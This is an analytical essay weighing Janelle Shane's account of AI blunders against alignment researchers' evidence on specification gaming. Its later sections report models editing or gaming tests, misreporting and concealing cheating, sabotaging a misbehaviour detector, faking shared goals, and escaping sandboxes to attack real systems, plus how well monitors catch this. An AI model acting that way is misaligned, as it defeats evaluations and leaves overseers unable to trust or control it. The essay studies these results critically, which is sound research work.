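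Whether a drawing resembles a unicorn is partly a matter of opinion, so Shane next asked for words. When she asked ChatGPT to draw the word "lies", it produced letters that clearly read "SIP". It called the result fairly accurate and, when she asked, denied that it said "SIP". To test whether ChatGPT was reading the shapes in its own way, she pasted the same drawing into a new conversation that didn't mention "lies". There ChatGPT read it as "HELLO", and Bard read it as "Google". Shane concluded that ChatGPT had stuck to "lies" because people in a conversation usually stay consistent, and that it fell back on a common word when it had no earlier statement to match.

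These failures are closely related to the earlier ones, but they read very differently. Nobody could mistake "Grankenstein" for expertise, while ChatGPT's praise for its unicorn drawings mentioned the horn, the legs and the tail, as a competent judge would.

### Coherence and trust

In slides for a 2023 talk at Northeastern University, Shane described the change as going from "bumbling failures" to "confident bullshitters". In Scientific American's *Please Don't Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*, she argued that people trust a chatbot's answers because the text is so coherent and companies often present the product as something that looks up information. She mentioned AI-generated guides to mushroom hunting that contained dangerous advice. She had not predicted that people would sell such books, or that there would be a market for glitchy or wrong text.

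Shane's worry can hold even as models improve, because it depends on how many errors readers miss as well as how many models make. Suppose an old program makes 50 errors in 100 answers, but they are so glaring that readers catch 49. A newer program makes only five in 100 answers, but they are so well written that readers catch two. Three errors then get past readers instead of one. If readers caught four of the five, the two programs would do equal harm, assuming all errors matter equally. For the newer program to do more harm, the share of errors that readers miss must grow by a larger factor than the number of errors shrinks. Here the share grows thirtyfold, from 2% to 60%, while the number of errors falls tenfold. Shane's examples give reasons to expect readers to miss a larger share, but they don't measure how much larger.

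Shane's own test of chatbots as reference works went badly. In 2023 she asked several of them to list the drawing prompts from her earlier posts. GPT-4 produced a made-up list labelled as the one for 2019. Bard gave a mummy, a graveyard and a black cat. Bing Chat, a Microsoft product that also ran on GPT-4, most often included some real prompts, such as "sluggalope", and filled the rest of the list with invented ones. Shane caught the errors immediately because she had written the originals, but someone asking about a stranger's blog would not have had that advantage.

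### Whether the kinds of mistake have stayed the same

Shane told Scientific American that the kinds of mistake these algorithms make are "the same that have been present in them going back to the very beginning". Her examples from image description fit this well. In 2018 an image labeller reported sheep in an empty green field, and in 2023 InstructBLIP reported spots on a plain brown giraffe. Both models gave a likely description instead of the true one.

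The history of Shane's text experiments fits less well. Char-rnn's mistakes were mostly things people wouldn't write, such as a costume called "masked scorby-babbersy". GPT-4's invented lists had the opposite problem. They made her strange originals more ordinary, closer to what she called "some generic mean", so a reader who had learned to spot AI text by its weirdness would have missed these mistakes.

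Some mistakes are also newer than char-rnn. In August 2024 people shared conversations in which ChatGPT said that "strawberry" contains two Rs. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* quotes one in which the user spells the word out and counts three, but ChatGPT repeats that there are two. The usual explanation is that the model receives the word as tokens, perhaps "straw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters. If so, the use of tokens, which helped to get rid of misspellings, also made letters harder to count.

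A year later OpenAI released GPT-5 and compared it to a helpful friend with "PhD-level intelligence". Gizmodo's reporter asked the free version which US states have an R in their names, then told it the answer was wrong. It kept to its answer and added that its earlier lists had missed states such as Washington and Wisconsin, neither of which contains an R. A model can pass the strawberry question because the answer was in its training data, so a slightly different question about letters better tests whether it can count them.

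These exchanges show that the errors could still happen in 2025, but not how often they did. If a chatbot answered a billion questions a day and got one in a million wrong, its users could still post a thousand embarrassing screenshots daily. To compare generations of models, researchers would need to ask each model the same questions several times, count every answer, and record refusals separately from errors. The answers of a free model from August 2025 are also weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

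Shane's claim is more persuasive as a claim about causes. She says that chatbots learn "to sound correct and be probable", with nothing that fundamentally ties them to accuracy, which would explain the giraffe, the unicorn and the invented lists. But almost any error by a program that learned to predict text could be described as a probable answer that happened to be false, so it is hard to say what mistake would count against her claim.

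In the same interview, she also gives a different diagnosis from the one in her book. She describes a "fundamental mismatch" between the information people ask for and what the training produces. On that account, sounding correct is a proxy for being correct and the fault lies in the objective, which is how an alignment researcher might describe the problem.

The two diagnoses apply to different parts of the problem. When GPT-4 failed to reproduce her old lists, a better memory would have helped, because a model that remembered the posts would also predict their text better. But no model remembers everything, and what it does when it doesn't know depends on how its developers score it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing averages 0.3 points and admitting ignorance scores zero.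 Making the model more capable may raise the 30% to 60%, so it makes fewer mistakes, but guessing is still the better strategy. If a wrong answer loses a point instead, guessing at 30% averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and the model does better to say it doesn't know.

### Which of the 2019 judgements still hold

The claim that AI has the brainpower of a worm is the easiest to drop. By 2022 the largest GPT-3 could take part in an interview, joke about taking over the world and write a list on request. Shane has warned against treating such performances as signs of sentience. She once had GPT-3 answer questions as if it were secretly a squirrel, to show that a program's fluent account of its inner life is no evidence that it has one. Her warning doesn't support the worm comparison, which was about ability.

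She also told Science Friday in 2019 that the narrower the problem, the smarter an AI seems. Her own costume experiments are evidence against that as a general rule. Char-rnn had trained only on a list of costumes, and GPT-2 did better with the same list because it had first learned from text on a wide range of subjects.

In 2025 Shane wrote that anything missing from the training data will be missing from the output, for ChatGPT as well as for char-rnn. This is a fair warning when the prompt doesn't supply the missing information. But her pandemic costumes of 2020 are a counterexample, since the pandemic wasn't in GPT-3's training data and a few sentences in the prompt were enough for it to write about the subject.

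The principle that AI does not understand the problem people want it to solve is harder to judge. The chatbots of 2023 responded to the request to draw a unicorn and assess the result, while char-rnn could not respond to requests at all. They failed at a later stage, in carrying out the request, and especially in comparing what they wrote with the drawing. Whether that is a lack of understanding depends on how broadly the word is defined.

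Her practical advice, to find out what a system can do and check its work, has held up best. She now goes further and says that generative AI is a poor choice for anything "where having the correct answer would be important". That seems too strong, because she also praises the use of AI in drug discovery, where correct answers matter a great deal and researchers test the promising combinations in a laboratory. Those systems are more specialised than chatbots, but the same reasoning applies to a chatbot's answer if the user can easily test it independently, which someone identifying a mushroom with an AI-generated guidebook cannot do.

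## Whether more capable models game their objectives more

The nonsense words in Shane's experiments disappeared as language models got better at predicting text. But alignment researchers expected specification gaming to become a harder problem as agents improved, and DeepMind's 2020 article on the subject predicted this. That prediction was based on scattered anecdotes. Researchers have since tested it by giving systems of different ability the same flawed objective and by counting how often language models cheat on programming tasks.

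How often a model games its objective is different from how cleverly it does so or how much harm results. A model could cheat less often than its predecessor and still cause more harm.

### Stronger agents with the same flawed reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used four simulated tasks: controlling cars on a motorway, setting COVID restrictions for a city, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, paired each with a true reward, and trained agents on the proxy alone. They varied the agents' ability mostly by changing the size of the neural network.

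In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway from a slip road. The true reward favoured short journeys, while the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks merged the car, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there.

As an invented example, suppose 19 cars on the motorway travel at 30 metres per second if the last car stops instead of merging, and all 20 travel at 27 if it merges. Stopping the car gives an average speed of (19 × 30)/20, or 28.5, so the proxy, average speed, is higher than if the car had merged.

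The true reward fell in five of the nine cases as the networks grew. In four of those five it fell abruptly at a certain size, because the agent had switched to a different kind of behaviour. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning. In some tasks, Pan and colleagues also saw the true reward fall when they trained an agent for longer or let it act more precisely.

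But in the other four cases a larger network did no harm. In *Riverraid*, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and did well on both measures. The researchers also deliberately wrote flawed proxies, so five failures in nine cases is weak evidence of how often real designers get a reward wrong. One of the five failures is also debatable. In the COVID simulation, a larger network imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure because the true reward included the political damage from restricting people before they could see an outbreak, but some epidemiologists would call the early restrictions good policy.

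### The point at which more training does harm

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied the same problem in language models. Developers often train language models to score well on a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Like any proxy, a reward model has faults. Collecting enough human judgements to measure them would have been expensive, so Gao and his co-authors used a large "gold" reward model in place of the humans. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, trained a language model to score well on the smaller ones, and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

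The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the formula

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

where R is the gain in the gold score and *d* measures how far training has moved the language model from where it started. (Technically, *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) α reflects how much the training helps, and β how fast the grader's faults eat into the benefit.

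The score peaks where the slope of the curve, α − β log *d* − β, equals zero. That happens at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β*d*. With sample values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at *d* = e, or about 2.72:

| *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 1.23 |
| 7.39 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.51 |

By *d* = 7.39 the training has undone all its own good, and beyond that the model is worse than when it started.

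Gao and colleagues found that β was smaller for larger graders, while α hardly changed. If β falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves to *d* = 4.48 and the gain there rises to 1.79. Optimisation against a larger grader can therefore go further before the gain starts to fall.

Gao and colleagues also tested two sizes of language model against the same grader, and the results did not fit the forecast that the larger model, with five times as many parameters, would exploit the grader more. The larger model gained less because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance as the smaller model's, and the gap between its two scores was almost the same. Two sizes are limited evidence, and Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a grader actively. They warned that the formula might break down for models that could.

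Later research has extended the formula without settling that question. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula also fits training methods with no separate grader, although another simple curve fitted about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original experiments varied the amount of preference data but did not produce an explicit law for it.

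The advantage of a bigger grader has turned out to be less dependable than the 2022 results suggested. *HARVE* (2026) reports testing eight open-source reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one that exploited a typical weakness of graders. The models' average rates of scoring the good answer higher ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%. The model with 20 billion parameters did worse on most types of exploit than several smaller models, including one with three billion. These models differed in training as well as size, whereas Gao and colleagues had compared graders of a single design.

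### Programming tasks that only a cheat can pass

Automated tests usually decide whether a language model has succeeded at a programming task. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, quote a developer whose AI assistant "just casually deleted my test file" instead of fixing the bug, much as GenProg once deleted the file of trusted answers. They also cite a study by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, which reported in June 2025 that the most capable models of the time were cheating in increasingly sophisticated ways. OpenAI's o3, for instance, had interfered with the clock that a scoring program relied on. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of research on evaluation, lists other cases from METR in which models exploited visible tests or stored answers.

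Such reports show that models cheat but not how often, because passing a test doesn't reveal whether the model cheated. To get around this, Zhong and colleagues took two existing sets of programming problems and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that identifies prime numbers, while a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. They told the models to follow the instructions when the two conflicted, so any model that passed must have cheated.

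GPT-5 performed best on the original problems. It also passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of real repairs to large programs, when one test had a wrong answer, and 54% when the researchers added a test that contradicted an existing one. It passed only 2.9% of the short, self-contained problems with one wrong test. More capable models generally cheated more. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so developers can evidently improve a model while reducing its cheating.

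The models differed more in how they cheated than in how often. On the contradictory tests, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time and GPT-5 54%. More than 79% of the Claude models' successful cheating consisted of editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks, such as writing a function that counted how many times it had run and changed its answer accordingly. Making the tests read-only would therefore have stopped much of the Claude models' cheating but less of the OpenAI models'.

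### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but cheating made it hard to say how capable the model was. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then estimates how long a task the model can complete half the time.

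METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task rules out. In one run, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
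| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If evaluators count cheating as failure, its success rate is 30%, which would put its time horizon below the length of those tasks. If they count cheating as success, the rate is 70% and the time horizon would be above that length. If they discard the four suspect runs, the rate is three out of six, or 50%, and the time horizon would equal that length.

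METR did not consider any of its three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure has its own drawback, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had kept trying. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested in its standard set-up. But METR did not think that Sol was much more capable than the other leading models, and its 11.3 hours was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer. Something other than capability must therefore explain much of its lead in cheating, so the result supports the alignment researchers' forecast less than it seems to. METR notes that the wording of the task and the surrounding software can also affect the rate.

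### Whether the strongest models cheat most

Results from later in 2026 suggest that gaming does not simply rise with capability. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the rates of reward hacking that the AI security company Gray Swan published for 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is not from the company's strongest line of models, had the highest rate, at 62.8%, followed by xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, while open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

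OpenAI's models had therefore gone from METR's highest rate to Gray Swan's lowest within months, but the tests differ too much for these results to be read as a trend. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released CheatBench, which hides a file containing the answer in each of its tasks. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, gives the results. Astra again had the lowest rate, but this time it was 48.2%, and Grok 4.6 had the highest at 81.5%. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of the game tasks and in all of the tasks involving complex reports or factual answers. Its rate varied far more between types of task than the average rate did between the best and worst models.

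Difficulty is probably part of the reason. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested coding models from Anthropic and several Chinese developers in November, but none from OpenAI. Nearly all tried to find the answers to hard problems instead of solving them, even though he had removed the answers from their reach. They rarely did this on easy problems. In the runs he examined, a model typically began by trying to solve the problem and went looking for the answer once it got stuck.

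This can make a more capable model appear more honest. Suppose a model cheats on 30% of the tasks it can't solve, and on none of the others. If it can solve 60 tasks out of 100, it cheats on 12. A better model with the same tendency might solve 90 and cheat on three. But people tend to give better models harder tasks, and if the better model can solve only 60 of those, it also cheats on 12. *ImpossibleBench* avoids this problem because no model can solve its tasks honestly. That makes the link it found between capability and cheating harder to dismiss, though it compared only eight models from three developers.

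The type of training seems to matter at least as much as capability. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero from the same base model but gave R1-Zero extra reinforcement learning. In a benchmark that the review *EvalSafetyGap* describes, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. This is consistent with the idea that rewarding a model for passing tests teaches it to pass them by any available means. But this is only one pair of models, and the review does not infer any general effect of scale from comparisons between different models.

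Models can game an objective even without training on the particular task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts the small test problems from *AI Safety Gridworlds* for language models. With no practice on these problems, frontier models earned high visible rewards but did badly on the hidden safety objectives. The paper concludes that gaming follows from optimising a proxy with a capable model, rather than from particular choices in training. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because every model had already been through its developer's training, and those developers may all have rewarded similar habits.

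### Whether the models knew

Sims's towers could not have known that he wanted them to walk. The models of 2025 and 2026 can usually describe what a programmer wants, so their failures can test Shane's third principle in a way that the older examples could not. If the principle explains those failures, the models should game a task because they have misunderstood it.

The instructions in *ImpossibleBench* prohibited modifying the tests, in capital letters, yet the Claude models still cheated most often by modifying them. A model that can repair a large program can very likely understand that instruction. But a model can lose track of one instruction among many, so breaking a rule does not prove that the rule played any part in its reasoning at the time.

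A log from CheatBench is more direct evidence. According to 24tv.ua, a Claude Opus model had failed seven times to design a protein when it found a file of another agent's finished calculations. It wrote that it should not look at the file or copy it, then read it. The instructions had not expressly forbidden this, so the model generated the objection itself. But this is another single anecdote, and a language model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its behaviour.

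NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models, and all of them tried to cheat. When the institute questioned them afterwards, many admitted it, but more than half the time they did not acknowledge that it was wrong. The institute also said that models did not reliably report their cheating and often didn't mention it in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

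These answers are difficult to interpret. A model that calls its behaviour cheating when asked can apply the word, but it may not have done so before being asked. If a model denies doing wrong, it may not recognise the norm, or it may be giving the answer its training made most likely. Shane could fairly cite the second half of the institute's finding as evidence that some of these systems still don't grasp what people object to.

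Concealment is better evidence, because a model has little reason to hide something that nobody would mind. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to conceal misbehaviour. It also says OpenAI told it about one type of incident in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence. METR also saw Sol reason a good deal about being in an evaluation. Gui likewise found models that recognised they were in a benchmark and kept trying to get the answers.

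Gui nevertheless calls the behaviour a learned shortcut, "not a sign of intelligence". He thinks models acquire it in training environments that leak the answers. He had no access to that training, so this is an inference, but it is plausible and doesn't require the models to have misunderstood anything. A model can learn a shortcut and still be able to explain why its users would dislike it. Bensinger's distinction between knowing what people want and acting on it fits these cases better than Shane's principle does.

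Her principle does explain some failures, and even some successes. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* reports that models sometimes behaved safely only because they had misunderstood the problem, so better understanding would have removed that protection.

### Incoherent accidents or a consistent wrong goal

A model that does something unwanted may be pursuing the wrong goal or merely floundering. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to tell these apart by giving models the same question many times, usually at least 30. They split the errors into two parts:

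error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A program that always outputs 13 has a bias of 3, a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A program that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half averages 10, so it has no bias, but its variance is 9. Both have a total error of 9, the sum of squared bias and variance. The first program is consistently wrong, as you would expect from a system with the wrong goal, while the second errs in both directions. Hägele and his co-authors call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first program and 1 for the second.

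The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the less coherent its errors were. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more coherent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were less coherent or about the same, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. Making the networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the right target before they learned to move towards it consistently.

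Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI may cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a misaligned goal. This is close to Shane's view of AI, and it comes from researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere who take misalignment seriously.

But incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even as total error falls. If a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, its incoherence is 20%. If a larger model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1, its incoherence is 50%, but its total error is a fifth of the small model's and its answers scatter less.

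More importantly, the experiments could hardly have detected gaming. For programming, the researchers measured error by how many tests a model's code failed, so a model that passed every test by cheating would have had an error of zero. They say they don't think the objectives of their tasks had any meaningful fault. When an objective is faulty, they split the bias into a part that comes from the objective and a part that comes from the model's failure to meet it. They worry that the part from the objective would come to dominate, because greater capability reduces the other part and the variance but doesn't change this one.

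For example, if the objective contributes a bias of 1, the model's own failings add a bias of 2, and the variance is 7, the total error is (1 + 2)² + 7 = 16, of which variance makes up 44%. If a better model cuts its own bias to 0.2 and its variance to 0.5, the error falls to 1.2² + 0.5 = 1.94, of which variance makes up 26%. A perfect learner would still have an error of 1, all of it from the badly stated objective. The paper therefore gives some support to Shane when people state the task correctly, and to Krakovna and her colleagues when people misstate it. It recommends relatively more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals.

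### What else a model learns by cheating

In November 2025 Anthropic published evidence that learning to cheat on programming tasks could lead a model to worse behaviour. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how researchers gave a model hints about manipulating rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to consider harmful goals and to pretend that it shared its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehaviour. Training on human feedback then made it behave well in conversation but not in programming.

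Anthropic's next experiment of this kind had a more reassuring result. In August 2026 its researchers trained a version of Claude, which they named Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it cheated inventively when a task was graded but behaved no worse than the ordinary Claude Opus when hacking, benchmarks or grades weren't involved. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, for example, but would do such things if the researchers said they would grade it and made a grader clearly visible. Exame's *Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026) adds that in simulated cybersecurity tests the model broke out of an isolated area and tried to obtain login credentials, but cautions that Anthropic had built the experiment to provoke such behaviour.

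The two experiments used different models and training, so comparing them doesn't show why the damage spread in one and stayed contained in the other. Containment is also less reassuring if a model can treat almost any task as graded.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to NDTV, OpenAI found that the models were looking for answers to the problem they had been set.

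A weaker model with the same tendency would have stayed inside. The cake in Shane's joke comes first only while the harmful solution is much harder, and by 2026 models aiming only for a good score could break into a real company. Gaming can therefore have more serious consequences as models become more capable, even if they don't do it more often.

### What reduces the cheating

Zhong and colleagues tried several remedies. In their strictest prompt, they told models to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and not to contort the code to pass it. In another experiment, they let models end a task by flagging it for a human.

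| Remedy | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest prompt | short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strictest prompt | short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter prompt | large programs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter prompt | large programs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to flag the task | large programs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to flag the task | large programs | o3 | 49% | 12% |

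The fall from 92% to 1% partly supports Shane's view. The loosest prompt asked the model to pass all the tests, which it could not do without cheating, and a clearer prompt largely solved the problem. But a clearer prompt helped much less on large programs, which are closer to real work, and the option to flag a task made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1.

Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero but worsened performance on the original problems, which could be solved honestly. Making the tests read-only avoided that drop but left the subtler tricks available. Another language model, used as a monitor, caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on large programs.

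Developers can also intervene during training. In its 2025 study, Anthropic changed the instructions a model saw during training to present reward hacking as allowed. The Decoder reports that this sharply reduced sabotage and deception, whereas strict warnings against hacking increased them. The theory is that a model with permission to cheat does not learn to associate cheating with malice. This result does not necessarily contradict *ImpossibleBench*, where strict wording helped, because that study changed the prompt of a finished model and measured how often it cheated. Anthropic intervened during training and measured what else the model did. Permission to hack reduced the sabotage and deception, but it does not necessarily make hacking less common.

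For models that learn from human preferences, Gao and colleagues suggest regularly replacing the grader with one trained on fresh judgements. If *k* graders each cover an equal part of the distance *d*, their formula predicts an extra gain of β*d* log *k*. With the earlier sample values, a model trained to *d* = 4 gains 1.23 against one grader and 4 against four graders in turn. This assumes that each new grader is as good as the first, and Gao and colleagues expect that beyond some number, adding graders will stop helping.

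The low rates that Gray Swan found for recent OpenAI and Anthropic models suggest that some such measures are working, though the reports do not identify which ones. The models might instead have learned to evade detection, a possibility METR had raised in advance. METR took some comfort from how overt Sol's misbehaviour was. OpenAI had noticed and reported it, and had refrained from training against the model's written reasoning, because such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR wrote, it could become more worried. Outside testers cannot rule out evasion by running more tests on a finished model. METR thinks they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

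## What a collection of funny anecdotes can prove

Zhong and colleagues designed their programming tasks so that they could count how often language models cheated. The funny stories of 2018, by contrast, spread because somebody remembered an odd result, thought other people would enjoy it and passed it on. Shane and the alignment researchers both used such stories to support general claims about AI, so the strength of either case depends partly on which results people passed on.

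### How the stories were chosen

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for people who work on digital evolution. They received 90 and picked 32 for a "greatest hits" collection, as they call it. An earlier version had 27, according to Slashdot's *Hilarious (and Terrifying?) Ways Algorithms Have Outsmarted Their Creators* (2018). Everyone behind a chosen story became a co-author of the paper. This helps because the people telling each story were there when it happened and put their names to it. But it also rewarded good stories, and nobody could become a co-author by reporting runs that had gone as planned.

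Before they were collected, these stories spread mostly by word of mouth, often as comic relief in talks. Researchers tended to treat an exploit as a nuisance, so they fixed the bug and left it out of the paper. The scientific literature therefore probably includes too few of these cases, whereas a collection consists almost entirely of them.

Krakovna used a different filter, including only behaviour that was clearly a hack and leaving out solutions that were merely surprising or poor. She estimated that creating and maintaining the list had taken her about ten hours. She says she put the entries into a common format, tidied the summaries and judged whether each entry fitted the definition. She doesn't mention checking independently that the behaviour in each entry had happened.

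Because of these filters, the collections can't show how much of AI's misbehaviour is incompetence and how much is gaming. Krakovna removed most of the incompetence on purpose. Shane mostly published what made her laugh, and a garbled costume is funnier than a sensible one. A count of examples would therefore overstate gaming if taken from Krakovna's list and incompetence if taken from Shane's blog, AI Weirdness.

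### The uneventful runs

Suppose researchers in one field run 1,000 experiments, and 5% of them produce an exploit worth telling. In another field they run a million, and 0.005% do. An editor who gathers every story gets 50 from each field, and the two collections could be equally varied and funny. A reader couldn't tell from the stories that the first field's rate is 1,000 times higher, because both collections leave out the uneventful runs.

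The size of a collection also doesn't show whether specification gaming is becoming more or less common. Krakovna's list went from 30 entries to 50 fairly quickly, but the copy from April 2024 has only about 60. Growth probably slowed because fewer people were sending in examples, rather than because specification gaming was dying out. Shortly afterwards, METR and others caught language models tampering with their tests.

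A collection can still prove that something happens, since one properly checked case is enough. It can also show that the behaviour recurs in very different systems. The cases on Krakovna's list come from evolutionary algorithms, reinforcement learning, automated program repair and rewards learned from human judgements, and they go back at least to 1994, so no single faulty simulator or careless laboratory could explain them all.

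Some of the stories are stronger evidence than a single data point because people understand why they happened. Scoring a simulated creature on its average speed from a standing start rewards height, as the calculation for a falling pole shows, however many researchers have seen it happen. Many of the cases also end with a small experiment. When Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune randomised the order of food and poison, the trick of eating every other object stopped working. If changing one thing makes a behaviour disappear, that is good evidence of what caused it, but not of how often it occurs elsewhere.

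Lehman and colleagues claim a little more than this, writing that the diversity of the anecdotes highlights "how common and widespread" such surprises are. "Widespread" seems fair, and "common" may well be true too. People who have spent their careers running these programs are in a good position to know, but the evidence that the surprises are common is their experience, not the 32 stories.

Shane's side has the extra difficulty that stories of blunders are weaker evidence that AI isn't smart enough than stories of exploits are that AI can find exploits. A system that does something once can do it, at least under those conditions, but one that fails once may still succeed the next time. A picture labeller that reports sheep in an empty field makes mistakes, but it may still be able to recognise a sheep. The difference between the two kinds of story doesn't support the alignment researchers'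 forecast, though, because the forecast is about a trend.

### The tank detector that learned the weather

The most famous story of this kind is older than most of the shared examples, and it probably never happened. In the usual version, researchers working for the US Army train a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network gets every photograph right, including those held back from training, but does no better than chance when the Pentagon tries it on a new batch. Eventually somebody realises that the network has learned to recognise the weather, because the photographs with tanks were all taken on cloudy days and the ones without tanks on sunny days.

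Gwern Branwen, whose list of examples went into Krakovna's, spent years looking for the source and published the results as *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. He found dozens of versions that contradict one another. In some, the tanks are in sunshine and the empty woods are under cloud. In others, the photos differ in the length of the shadows, the presence of trees or a roll of film developed too dark. Sometimes the researchers discover the mistake within hours, and sometimes they are embarrassed in front of military officers when the network fails. One man remembered hearing a version about pigeons in 1984. None of the versions can be traced to a report of the failed experiment.

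The earliest printed version Branwen found is from 1992, by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. Jeff Kaufman, who did his own search, quotes their wording in *Detecting Tanks*. They introduce the story as a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus omits that word from an almost identical version in a book he published the same year.

Branwen's best guess is that the story began with a question from an audience member. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in an email that, about half a century earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles on a network that could detect tanks. He had suggested from the audience that it had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Fredkin didn't claim that anyone had confirmed this. The talk may have been about work that Laveen Kanal and a colleague did for the Army in the early 1960s. Their method reduced photographs to edges and outlines, which discards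 overall brightness, so it probably could not have made that mistake. Kanal recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. If this was the project, secrecy kept the researchers from publishing the results that might have ended the rumour.

This reconstruction is partly guesswork, and a failed search can't prove that no army ever made this mistake with the weather in its tank photographs. But people have told the story as fact for decades, so it should have at least one identifiable witness.

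The story of Sims's tower is supported by a record from the time. According to Branwen, Sims warned in a 1994 paper that it can be necessary to stop creatures from reaching high speeds "by simply falling over". There is also a video. Lehman and colleagues' account, more than 20 years later, agrees with what Sims wrote.

The tank story also has a real counterpart. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich ran a project to recognise 54 classes of insect. His student workers photographed the specimens one class at a time. The insects were in alcohol, and the bubbles that formed in it differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the parts of each picture it relied on showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich said he was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)". So the tank story's lesson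 about collecting data is sound, and a teacher can use the insect project to illustrate it.

Branwen thinks people should stop telling the tank story even as a parable, because it doesn't show how common or serious the problem is. Instead, he cites a 2011 test by Torralba and Efros, who took a program that had learned to recognise cars from one collection of pictures and tried it on another. Its accuracy fell from 57% to 36%. The loss was substantial, but the program had still learned something about cars, unlike the network in the story, which had learned nothing about tanks.

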